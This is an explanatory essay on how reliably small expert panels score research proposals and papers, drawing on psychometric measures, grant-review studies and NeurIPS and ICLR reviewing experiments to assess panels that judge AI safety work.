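# How reliably small panels of experts can judge the value of AI safety research

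## What a small panel measures and how agreement is counted

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People who fund such research or award prizes for it commonly ask a handful of experts to judge which work is good. Suppose a foundation receives thirty proposals on alignment, the branch that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Three qualified people read all thirty and score each from 1 to 10. The foundation averages the scores, ranks the proposals and pays for the top five. Would three other equally qualified people have picked the same five? And would either panel's choices be the proposals that turn out to matter?

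Panels like this one usually have two to ten members. They are used by grantmakers, prize committees and the organisers of hackathons (short research competitions, often held over a weekend). AI developers also use them when they pay expert annotators to judge which of two model answers is better or safer. The panels stay small because few people can tell good safety work from bad.

A panel's scores are reliable if a second panel would agree with them, and valid if they track the real worth of the research. Most of the statistics in this area concern reliability, because a table of scores is enough to estimate it.

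### The parts of a score

Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with measurement, treats a score as a sum. The version that ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, give for any set of raters looks like this when applied to the thirty proposals:

score = overall mean + shared value + judge offset + remaining error

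A proposal's shared value is the average score it would get from a very large number of qualified judges, minus the overall mean. A judge's offset is how much higher or lower that judge scores than the average judge would on the same proposals. The remaining error is everything else that affects the score. If the overall mean is 5, a proposal with a shared value of +1 gets a 7 (5 + 1 − 1 + 2) from a judge whose offset is −1 and whose remaining error on this proposal is +2.

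The shared value depends on who counts as qualified. A pool of interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, may value a proposal quite differently from a pool that includes people who work on policy. Ten Hove and colleagues recommend nearly always treating the judges as a sample from a wider pool, even when the organiser asked whoever was available. But judges chosen for convenience, such as three friends of the organiser, are a weak basis for conclusions about that pool.

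The remaining error is partly a judge's own considered reaction to a particular proposal and partly noise from things like tiredness or a misread paragraph. To separate the two, judges would have to score the same proposal more than once.

If the parts are unrelated, their variances add up. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a variance of 4 corresponds to a typical deviation of 2 points. Suppose that across the thirty proposals the shared values have a variance of 1, the judge offsets 1, and the remaining error 4. These numbers are invented, but a large remainder is realistic. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) fitted this kind of model to scores that 412 scientists gave to 48 proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. The proposals' average scores differed very little, reviewers differed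 somewhat, and the remainder was by far the largest part of the variance.

Single-rater reliability, written r, is the share of the variation in individual scores that comes from differences between the items judged. Statisticians call it an intraclass correlation. In the example all three judges read all thirty proposals, so a harsh judge pulls every proposal down by the same amount and the ranking does not change. The offsets drop out, and

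r = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2

This is also the expected correlation between two judges' scores. If each proposal had its own three judges, some proposals would draw harsh ones by chance. The offsets would then count as error, and r would fall to 1 / (1 + 1 + 4), or 0.17. The offsets also count as error if the foundation funds everything above a fixed score, say 7, because a harsh panel would then fund less. On many real panels, judges share only some of their proposals. For rankings from such panels, ten Hove and colleagues count part of the offset variance as error, and that part grows as the overlap shrinks.

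To estimate r from the foundation's table, one first subtracts each judge's average from that judge's scores, which removes the offsets. The next step is to compare how much the three scores for a single proposal vary with how much the thirty proposal averages vary. In the example, the variance within proposals should be about 4. The variance of the averages should be about 2.33, because each average carries a third of the error variance (1.33) on top of the variance of the shared values. Subtracting the 1.33 leaves 1, which is the variance of the shared values.

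This works on average, but a single round gives only a rough answer. If the errors follow a bell curve, an estimate of 0.2 from thirty proposals and three judges has a 95 per cent interval of about zero to 0.45. If the true value is 0.2, roughly one round in twenty would produce an estimate of zero or below. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) warn that in grant review, where two or three reviewers per proposal are common, the usual methods can return exactly zero even when reviewers agree to some extent. An organiser who calculates r from one small round should treat it as a guess and draw on larger studies as well. The single-reviewer figures that Erosheva and colleagues collected from earlier research on grant review range from zero to 0.41, so 0.2 is a reasonable value to use in the examples that follow.

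### Percentages and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases on which two judges give the same answer. It is misleading when judges reject most proposals, because they will often agree by chance. If two judges each choose three of the thirty proposals for funding and have no picks in common, they still agree on 24 rejections, which is 80 per cent agreement. With one pick in common, they agree on 26 of the thirty, or 87 per cent. Two judges who each say yes at random one time in ten would agree 82 per cent of the time on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

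Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, takes this chance agreement out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The judges who share one pick have a kappa of 0.26, and the judges who share none have a kappa of −0.11.

Kappa suits verdicts such as fund or reject better than it suits scores, because in its basic form it treats a 6 against a 7 as the same disagreement as a 2 against a 9. The intraclass correlation takes the size of the gap into account. The two measures can therefore differ widely for the same kind of judging, and their figures are not directly comparable. Bornmann (2014), in *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review*, cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies of journal reviewers in which the average intraclass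 correlation was 0.34 and the average kappa 0.17.

In *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, Koo and Li (2016) list ten forms of intraclass correlation, each with its own assumptions, and ask researchers to say which one they used. Ten Hove and colleagues point out that agreement in the same dataset can be rated "poor" or "almost perfect" depending on the coefficient chosen. A reported agreement of 0.5 means little until the reader knows whether it refers to one judge or to the average of several, and whether differences in the judges' harshness lower it.

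### What averaging several judges buys

The foundation does not act on one judge's score. It acts on the average of three, and in an average the errors partly cancel. If they are independent of one another, averaging n scores divides the error variance by n. For three judges the error variance falls from 4 to 1.33, and the share of variation that comes from the proposals rises to 1 / (1 + 1.33), or 0.43. This is panel reliability, written R. Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published the general rule in 1910, and it needs only r and the number of judges:

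R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI-written replies to invented messages from people with mental health problems. Each psychiatrist scored every reply on eight qualities, including empathy and likely harm. Pooled over the eight qualities, the reliability of a single rater was 0.269 and the reliability of the three-person average was 0.525. The formula also gives 0.525 for three judges with a single-rater reliability of 0.269.

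The square root of R is the correlation between the panel's average and the shared value. For three judges with r = 0.2, it is 0.65. The last column of the table gives the chance that the panel's average ranks the better of two proposals higher when their shared values are one point apart, which is as far as a typical proposal lies from the mean. The errors are again assumed to be bell-shaped with variance 4.

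| Judges | Panel reliability R | Correlation with shared value (√R) | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 79% |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 89% |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 92% |

So the foundation's panel of three gets the order of such a pair wrong about one time in four. Adding two judges helps noticeably, but after that the gains shrink while the work keeps growing. Three judges have to do 90 readings in total, while a reliability of 0.8 requires sixteen judges and 480 readings. There may not be sixteen people who are both qualified and willing.

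The formula also assumes that judges' errors are independent, an assumption that panels easily violate. Judges who talk before they score pick up each other's mistakes. This makes their scores more alike, which raises the estimate of r and makes R overstate how well a new panel would agree with them. Discussion may still lead to better decisions, but a reliability figure based on scores the judges settled on together is little help in predicting what an independent panel would have done.

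### The same judges on a shortlist

Reliability depends on both the judges and the pool of items. Suppose the foundation first removes the weak proposals and gives the same three people a shortlist whose shared values have a variance of only 0.25. The judges' errors are as large as before, so the error variance is still 4. Single-rater reliability is now 0.25 / (0.25 + 4), or about 0.06. For the panel of three, R drops from 0.43 to 0.16, and reaching a panel reliability of 0.8 would take 64 judges. This fall in measured reliability when the items are similar in quality is called range restriction.

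A low reliability is hard to interpret on its own, because it depends on how much the proposals in the pool differ. In two sets of real grant scores, Erosheva and colleagues found panel reliabilities above 0.6 across all submissions, but estimates for the top proposals alone were likely to be zero. They argue that such zeros don't prove peer review is arbitrary, because the reviewers scored with the whole range of applications in mind. That seems a fair defence of the reviewers, but it is less help to a funder choosing within the shortlist, where the low figure is the one that applies. A panel can separate strong proposals from weak ones and still be close to guessing among the strong ones. The error variance is a steadier guide than r for comparing panels that read different pools, and in the example it is 4 in both cases.

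### Agreement and worth

The shared value is the opinion of a large crowd of qualified people, who can be wrong about whether the research is good. Let v be the correlation between shared value and real worth. If the judges' errors are unrelated to real worth, the panel's average correlates with real worth at v × √R. With v at 0.5, this correlation is 0.33 for three judges and 0.45 for sixteen. It can't exceed 0.5 however many judges are added, because more judges can bring the panel closer to the field's opinion but can't correct that opinion.

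High agreement can come from a bad method. In the data that Forscher and colleagues analysed, reviewers agreed most on the criterion that concerns the applicant. Forscher and colleagues speculate that this is because reviewers can count publications and past grants. Anyone who counts the same list gets about the same number, so the method is reliable, but a long list doesn't guarantee a good project. A safety panel that gave high marks to well-known laboratories could look very consistent for the same reason.

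A panel can also judge accurately when its members disagree, though this case gets less attention. Suppose a proposal's value is the sum of two unrelated things, the importance of its problem and the soundness of its method. One judge scores only the importance and another scores only the method, both perfectly. The average of their scores ranks the proposals exactly right, even though the correlation r between the scores is zero, which is usually taken to mean that the panel is useless. The calculation treats each judge's special knowledge as error. Editors and funders who pick reviewers with different expertise are relying on something like this, and they should expect lower reliability figures as a result.

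Experts in the same discipline can also legitimately disagree about how to interpret and apply a criterion. Lee (2012), in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, argues that critics who treat low agreement as damning overlook such disagreements. One of the eight qualities the psychiatrists rated was how well each reply explained the limits of what an AI can offer, and single-rater reliability on it was just 0.087. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies the same score, 2 out of 5, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not to a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help, and gave scores that averaged 1.7 points higher. Correcting for harshness would close that gap in the averages but recover little else, because a judge who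 gives nearly every item the same score provides almost no information about which items are better.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts hold coherent clinical philosophies, which are lost when their scores are averaged. The interviews are good evidence that some of the disagreement is of this kind, but it is harder to tell how much. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so after steady differences in harshness are accounted for, the remaining error combines principled objections to particular replies with lapses of attention. Having the psychiatrists rescore some of the replies some weeks later, without seeing their first scores, would have begun to separate the two, because principled objections should recur far more often than lapses.

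## How far grant reviewers agree

Grant review is the well-studied process most similar to a safety research panel. A few experts score each proposal before the work is done, and the funder averages their scores. Public funders keep these scores, so researchers can measure agreement across tens of thousands of proposals.

### Scores from the large funders

In *Chance and consensus in peer review* (1981), Cole, Cole and Simon took 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had already decided on and sent them to new reviewers. The NSF had funded about half of them. The new scores would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions. Tossing a coin both times would have reversed half, so the process was midway between chance and perfect consistency.

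Few funders pay for a second round of reviews, so most later studies estimate reliability from a funder's ordinary scores. *Improving the peer-review process for grant applications* (Marsh, Jayasinghe and Bond, 2008) used 10,023 ratings from the Australian Research Council. It found a single-rater reliability of about 0.2 in both the sciences and the humanities, and concluded that funding depended substantially on chance. *Are peer reviews of grant proposals reliable?* (Jerrim and de Vries, 2020) also found a reliability of 0.2, in about 15,000 reviews of 4,000 British social science proposals. Reviewers nominated by the applicants gave generous scores, which did not correlate with those of independent reviewers.

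Agreement also varies by field. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) analysed 23,414 reviews of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund, which covers every discipline. Single-rater reliability was 0.26 overall and ranged from 0.18 in the biosciences to 0.32 in the humanities. Grant size made almost no difference to reliability.

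Two fields can have similar reliability even when reviewers disagree much more in one than in the other. Mutz and colleagues modelled the spread of scores in each field and found a reliability of 0.23 in the social sciences and 0.21 in the natural sciences. Yet on the fund's 100-point scale, the error variance was about 242 in the social sciences and 134 in the natural sciences. Social science reviewers disagreed much more, but the proposals they reviewed also differed more, so the ratio of the two was similar in both fields.

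The largest and newest dataset comes from Norway. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four funders and used 89,284 of them in its main analysis. Single-rater reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. The lowest figure was for the Foundation Dam, a health charity whose reviewers also had the smallest average disagreement in points. Its scores were tightly bunched, so even small disagreements were large compared with the differences between applications. An organiser whose judges score within a point of each other therefore also needs to know how far apart the items are to tell whether the judges are reliable.

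The best-known counterexample, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015), found very high agreement among reviewers of European Union fellowships and grants. The same caution applies to this result, which the paper suggested was partly due to the high quality of the proposals.

Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) has higher agreement among reviewers than most funders. Its *Report of the work of the Peer Review Analysis Committee* attributes 32 to 42 per cent of the variation in scores for Investigator Grants in 2019 and 2020 to differences in application quality. With nearly five assessors per application, that gives a panel reliability of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. But 70 per cent of the score is for the applicant's track record, which reviewers find easiest to agree on, so a funder judging new ideas from little-known people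 shouldn't expect reliability this high.

Even here, 12 per cent of applications in 2019 and 14 per cent in 2020 had at least one assessment whose removal would have moved them across the funding line.

The table lists these funders alongside two sets of American scores that are central to the dispute below. The panel figures for NHMRC and the American Institute of Biological Sciences come from applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the single-reviewer figures.

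| Funder | Proposals | One reviewer | Panel average (reviewers) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | 0.26 | 0.50 (2.8) | Mutz and colleagues |
| Research Council of Norway | 21,627 | 0.23 | 0.50 (3.5) | Hesselberg and colleagues |
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 1,050 | 0.29 | 0.65 (4.7) | Hesselberg and colleagues |
| Kavli Trust, Norway | 297 | 0.26 | 0.61 (4.5) | Hesselberg and colleagues |
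| Foundation Dam, Norway | 1,716 | 0.18 | 0.50 (4.6) | Hesselberg and colleagues |
| NHMRC Investigator Grants | 3,633 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.69–0.78 (4.9) | NHMRC |
| American Institute of Biological Sciences | 72 | 0.37–0.43 | 0.64–0.69 (3) | Erosheva and colleagues |
| US National Institutes of Health, strong proposals | 48 | 0.08 | 0.20 (3) | Forscher and colleagues |

In most of these schemes, each application had its own mix of reviewers, so differences in how harshly reviewers score count as error. A small safety panel could avoid this error by having every member read every proposal, but how much it would gain is uncertain. At NHMRC, consistent differences in assessors' generosity made up 17 to 26 per cent of the variation, and without them single-rater reliability would have been about 0.43 to 0.55. In Norway, putting every reviewer's scores on a common scale reduced disagreement by only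 about 1.5 per cent.

### The dispute over zero agreement

The lowest figures come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of medical research in the United States. Forscher and colleagues estimated that three reviewers of its proposals reach a panel reliability of 0.2 and that it takes twelve to reach 0.5. Turning the Spearman–Brown formula round gives the reliability of one reviewer:

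r = R / (n − (n − 1)R)

A single reviewer's reliability is 0.2 / (3 − 0.4) when calculated from the three-reviewer figure, and 0.5 / (12 − 5.5) when calculated from the twelve-reviewer figure. Both are about 0.08, well under half the figure for most other funders. For judgments of a proposal's significance, a panel would need 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) found even lower reliability in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They recruited 43 experienced reviewers to sit on four panels modelled on NIH's own, and gave them 25 real cancer research proposals. Single-rater reliability, estimated from the scores reviewers wrote down before meeting, was zero, with a 95 per cent interval extending to 0.14. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed a proposal than on what it proposed. In an interview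 for *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), the researchers said that individual reviewers were consistent with themselves but differed from one another in how many points they took off for a given number of weaknesses.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee argue in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability* that the estimate of zero does not prove peer review arbitrary, as some readers had concluded, because the 25 proposals were too alike. All of them eventually won NIH funding, nine after revision. To show the effect of such a selection, they used 72 applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences, both strong and weak, each with three independent scores. Single-rater reliability across all 72 was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the estimation method. When they kept only the few applications with the best average scores, the estimate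 often fell to near zero.

This is good evidence that reviewers can tell a strong proposal from a hopeless one. It explains Pier's estimate of zero reliability less completely, because Erosheva and colleagues picked the top applications using the same scores whose reliability they then estimated. Applications reach the top fifth partly through lucky scores, and selecting by average score narrows the spread of the remaining averages whatever the applications are worth. Suppose single-rater reliability is 0.37, so that error makes up 36 per cent of the variance of three-reviewer averages, and everything follows a bell curve. Keeping only the top fifth shrinks the variance of the averages to 22 per cent of what it was, which is less than error alone should produce, so the estimate comes out at zero. But the applications still differ, because the part of the scores that reviewers share keeps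 about half its original variance, and new reviewers reading the same top fifth would show a reliability of about 0.23.

Pier's reviewers were a new set in this sense, since NIH had picked the winners on earlier scores. The better that selection was, the further their agreement should fall. If NIH had picked the top fifth perfectly, the same calculation would give about 0.11 instead of 0.23. Pier's interval includes 0.11 but not 0.23. Range restriction could therefore account for most of the drop, but only if NIH's selection was very good, which a critic of peer review is unlikely to assume. There may be other causes. For example, the researchers had removed the applicants' names, and with them some of the information on which reviewers agree most.

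Pier's result still shows that reviewers agreed very little about which of these strong proposals were better. The exact zero should not be taken literally, because with only two to four reviewers per proposal it could easily have arisen by chance. Forscher and colleagues had about 26 reviewers per proposal and found a reliability of 0.08 in a similarly strong pool. That is probably the better estimate of how far reviewers agree when choosing among good proposals at NIH. Erosheva and colleagues are right that it is weak evidence about the first cut, where proposals vary widely in quality and reliability of 0.2 to 0.4 is normal.

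Reviewers for the American Institute of Biological Sciences also agreed less about the best applications than about the poorer ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81 to 82 per cent of cases for the poorer applications, but in only 33 to 35 per cent for the best. Chance agreement on rejections explains part of that gap, but a funder with money for one application in ten still has to choose among the applications on which reviewers agree least.

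### How many reviewers close scores would need

In 2008 an NIH working group suggested that four or more people should review each application. Kaplan and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, objected that four reviewers were too few to give the precision NIH expected of its scores. If reviewers' scores for an application typically differ from their mean by one point, the average of n reviewers' scores has a 95 per cent margin of error of 1.96 / √n points. That margin is about one point either way with four reviewers, half a point with 16, and a tenth of a point with 384.

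Funders routinely act on smaller differences than that. In 2019, the lowest score to win an NHMRC Ideas Grant was 5.383 on a seven-point scale, and NHMRC sought four assessors for each application. Most final scores in that round were within about half a point of the mean, so many applications missed funding by a few hundredths of a point.

Adding reviewers makes decisions more reliable but takes more time. When NHMRC moved from four assessors to five for each Ideas Grant application, it estimated that each extra review would take three hours, which comes to 988 eight-hour working days over 2,635 applications. In *Menage a Quoi?*, Snell (2015) used data from a Canadian fellowship competition in which 100 applications each had nine independent scores. By repeatedly drawing smaller panels from the nine, Snell found that five reviewers were a practical optimum. Chance played a large part in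 decisions with fewer than five, and adding more brought little improvement. Decisions were least stable for applications in the middle of the ranking. This suggests that a small panel could save time by settling the clear cases with two or three reviews each and using its remaining reviews on applications near the cutoff.

### What discussion does

Many funders hope that a meeting will resolve disagreement among reviewers. Members of a panel do agree more after they meet. Researchers need at least two panels reading the same proposals to find out whether meeting also brings a panel closer to what another equally good panel would decide.

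At the Academy of Finland in 2012, Fogelholm and colleagues randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that reviewed the same 65 health research applications. Discussion did not make the results more reliable than the reviewers' independent scores. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2017) gives the study's reliability as about 0.23.

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, filmed the meetings of the four cancer panels and compared scores from before and after discussion. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Within panels, alpha rose from 0.09 before discussion to 0.67 in the final scores. Agreement between the panels' average scores fell from 0.23 to −0.05.

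Discussion can lead panels to different scores for the same application, as happened with one the researchers called Molloy. Two panels began with the same average from their three assigned reviewers, a 3 on NIH's scale, where 1 is best and 9 is worst. In one panel, the three reviewers were about to settle on 4 when the chairperson remarked that 4 was a very good score for an application with such serious concerns, and all three immediately changed to 5. That panel's final score was 5.0, and the other panel's was 3.0. If a funder's decisions depend on small fractions of a point, the remark could have kept the applicant from getting the grant.

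Some of the agreement within panels comes from the rules. At NIH, the three assigned reviewers announce their final scores, and the other members are expected to vote within that range. The evidence that discussion pushed panels apart is weaker than the alphas suggest. Panels discussed and gave final scores to only the better half of their applications, so range restriction probably explains part of the fall in alpha. For the twelve applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the highest and lowest panel scores widened from 0.7 to 1.3 points, but with so few applications that could be chance. It is safer to conclude that discussion did not bring the panels closer, which was also the result in Finland.

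The simple model from the thirty-proposal example explains why. There, two independent panels of three had an expected correlation of 0.43. Now let each panel talk until its members all give the same score:

- If they settle on the average of their first scores, agreement inside the panel becomes perfect and the correlation between panels stays at 0.43. The meeting has changed nothing except how confident everyone feels.
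- If they all defer to one forceful member, agreement inside the panel is again perfect, but the correlation between panels drops to 0.2, because each panel now has the reliability of one judge.
- If somebody points out a flaw that the others missed and that most qualified readers would accept, errors really do shrink and the panels move closer together.

The three cases look the same to people in the meeting. An organiser can protect against the second case by collecting written scores before anyone speaks and keeping them. Comparing these with the final scores shows how much the meeting changed each proposal's score, but only another panel can show whether the change was an improvement.

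Discussion often changes results less than its cost would suggest. In the research that Guthrie and colleagues reviewed, it changed about 10 per cent of funding decisions. NHMRC had its own evidence that meetings had only a modest effect on final scores, and many assessors complained that their panels lacked the expertise for some applications. From 2020 it stopped using panel meetings for its two largest schemes, a change that the pandemic sped up. Each application now goes to its own set of well-matched assessors, who score it independently and explain their scores in comments that its other assessors can read. NHMRC checks scores that lie far from the rest. Assessors may still alert each other to a missed flaw this way, without a meeting that a persuasive chair could sway.

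### Training and feedback

If reviewers differ in how they use the scale, teaching them to use it the same way ought to help. The most encouraging result is from Sattler and colleagues (2015), who found a reliability of 0.89 among participants shown an 11-minute training video and 0.61 among those given only written information. But as Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021) point out in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, the participants scored statements that matched particular points on the scale, not proposals. People can evidently learn what each score is supposed to mean, though two reviewers who know this can still disagree about which score a proposal deserves.

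Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues tested giving feedback to reviewers of real grant applications at the Foundation Dam. They randomly divided 42 reviewers, who handled about 70 applications each, into two groups. Reviewers in one group got two short reports comparing their scores with those of the whole committee. The other group got one general report showing the distribution of the committee's scores. The typical gap between two reviewers of the same application, on a ten-point scale, fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points with individual feedback and from 2.0 to 1.8 with the general report. The difference between the groups could be due to chance.

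The trial was small, and the general report may also have helped reviewers, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from feedback. The reliability of a three-reviewer average across all applications rose from 0.33 to 0.43 between the two years, but every group received a report, so there is no way to know whether the reports contributed. A later review by Cochrane, which compiles medical evidence, found only ten controlled trials of reviewer training across grant and journal review, and no clear evidence that any method works.

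The 2026 Norwegian data suggest that training reviewers is unlikely to have a large effect. Only 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement came from stable differences between reviewers, and most of the rest depended on the particular pairing of reviewer and application. Hesselberg and colleagues therefore recommend clearer criteria, worked examples of what each score means and more time for each review. These recommendations are sensible, but the data cannot show that they work, because the funders did not fully record which of these measures they already used.

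Choosing reviewers with closer expertise did not raise agreement in Norway either. Reviewers picked for knowledge of an application's subject disagreed more than general panel members, by about 15 per cent of the average disagreement, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Specialists may notice problems on which informed people disagree, and funders may send them the hardest applications. Reviewers assigned to examine an application in depth disagreed slightly less, by about 6 per cent.

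## How far machine learning conference reviewers agree

Researchers send much of the technical work on AI safety, such as interpretability studies, to general machine learning conferences. Two of the largest are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). At both, three or four reviewers usually score each finished paper, the authors reply, and the reviewers discuss the paper. A senior researcher called an area chair then recommends accepting or rejecting it. NeurIPS has twice tested its reviewing by sending a set of papers to two separate committees, a test that grant funders rarely pay for. ICLR publishes its reviewers' scores, including those for rejected papers.

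### Two committees for the same paper

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the first experiment, which they ran as NeurIPS programme chairs in 2014. They split the reviewers at random into two committees, and both committees reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. Of these 166 papers, both committees accepted 22 and rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (26 per cent). Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

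Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 without telling the reviewers, after submissions had grown more than fivefold (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The results hardly changed. The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent, and each again rejected about half the papers the other accepted. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.33 for 2014 and 0.34 for 2021.

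Rejections were more repeatable than acceptances, mainly because there were more of them. A second committee would have accepted only 15 per cent of the papers that the first rejected. A funder who treats one NeurIPS acceptance as proof that a safety paper is good is relying on a decision that had roughly even odds of going the other way. The committees agreed even less on which papers to highlight with a talk. One chose 29 and the other 25, with only three in common. Chairs also considered how broadly a paper would appeal, but picking prizewinners from a strong field is a similar task.

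Beygelzimer and colleagues asked chairs about the papers on which the two committees had reached different decisions. In 48 per cent of responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45 per cent the chair sided with their own committee, and in 7 per cent with the other committee. In some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed.

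The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before rebuttal and discussion and at 0.586 afterwards. As in the grant panels, discussion barely increased agreement between separate groups. Rebuttals may have increased it slightly more than these figures show, because some authors replied only to the committee that had scored their paper higher, which would tend to push the two committees' scores apart.

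Inverting the Spearman–Brown formula gives a single-rater reliability for 2021 of 0.25 if each average came from four reviews, or 0.31 if it came from three. The 2014 committees' averages correlated at 0.55, which implies a single-rater reliability of about 0.29 with three reviews per average. These figures are a little above the 0.2 common in grant review.

Cortes and Lawrence give a higher figure. They split the variance of the 2014 scores into 1.28 for what reviewers of a paper shared, 0.24 for differences in harshness and 1.27 for opinions particular to one reviewer. With harshness removed, about half the variation in scores is subjective, so single-rater reliability is 0.50. At that reliability, the average scores of two groups of three reviewers should correlate at 0.75, but the correlation between committees was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence regard this as consistent with their estimate,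 but 0.50 is the correlation expected between two single reviewers. A likely reason for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee influence one another, so some of their agreement does not extend to the other committee. If so, the subjective part of a score is closer to 70 per cent than to half.

One result from 2021 is more relevant to safety because it concerns papers that reviewers flagged for ethics review, over issues such as privacy or harmful applications. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees agreed on 96 per cent of papers because they flagged so few, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.11. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the small overlap to reviewers' uncertainty about what to flag. A flag is not a judgment of research quality, but the result suggests that a general pool of reviewers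 will not reliably notice the same risks.

### Scores and later citations

Seven years after the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 submissions. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' average scores had almost no correlation with the logarithm of citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones.

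The contrast is probably less sharp than that. NeurIPS chose the accepted papers largely on their scores, so those scores cover a narrower range, which lowers the first correlation. The second may be partly due to rejected papers with better scores probably finding better-known venues, where more people would see them. Even so, the top scores were a poor guide to influence. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

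Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted the citations of accepted papers better than their scores did, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clear writing both makes reviewers more confident and attracts citations. Reviewers' answers to a yes-or-no question about whether the paper could have a major impact had a slightly lower correlation with citations, at 0.16.

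Cortes and Lawrence also warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake. They would rather committees' mistakes varied, so that the same type of paper is not wrongly rejected every time. This matters for safety work that looks unusual to machine learning reviewers, such as an argument about systems that do not exist yet. If most reviewers expect benchmark results, greater agreement among them could mean they reject such work more consistently.

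### Five years of first-round ratings at ICLR

In November 2026, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, reported that ICLR's first-round ratings had become less informative every year since 2023. They used ratings recorded before or early in the discussion. In their model, each paper has a quality, and quality varies across papers with a variance of 1. Each review equals that quality plus an independent error with variance v, and the review form rounds the result to one of a few rating levels. Two readings of the same paper, before rounding, then correlate at

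1 / (1 + v)

Fitting the model to the ratings gave a v of 2.73 for 2023 and 4.21 for 2027, which correspond to correlations of 0.27 and 0.19. Each correlation is the reliability of a single reviewer's rating. Differences in harshness count as error because the data do not identify reviewers. "Quality" here means the part of their judgments that reviewers share, and this shared judgment can still be wrong.

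The correlations in the table are estimates from real ratings. The last three rows come from simulated conferences with each year's noise, rating scale and number of reviews per paper. These conferences accept the 32 per cent of papers with the highest average first-round rating, roughly the share ICLR accepted in 2024 and 2025.

| ICLR | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
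| Papers reviewed | 4,833 | 6,954 | 11,423 | 18,791 | 40,458 |
| Correlation between two readings | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Accepted papers truly in the top 32% (simulated) | 67.5% | 65.7% | 64.8% | 63.9% | 58.5% |
| Accepted list returning on a rerun (simulated) | 56.4% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 52.4% | 47.0% |
| Top-tenth papers rejected (simulated) | 13% | 15% | 16% | 17% | 25% |

If a conference selected papers at random and then repeated the selection, it would again accept 32 per cent of the papers it accepted the first time. Even the simulated 2027 conference does better than that, but it rejects a quarter of the papers that reviewers as a whole would place in the top tenth.

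Noisier ratings caused only a small part of the sudden drop in 2027. ICLR also replaced its six rating levels with four, and by early November papers had an average of 3.1 reviews, down from 3.9 the year before. When Arbuzov and colleagues changed these factors one at a time in the simulation, the extra noise alone raised the rejection rate for top-tenth papers by about one percentage point, out of a total rise of eight.

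The coarser scale makes paper selection worse because it produces ties. In the simulated 2027 conference, 21 per cent of papers have an average rating exactly at the cutoff, and the model selects among them at random. Real area chairs would read the reviews, so the actual loss may be smaller. A three-judge panel can avoid much of the problem by using a ten-point scale instead of a four-point one.

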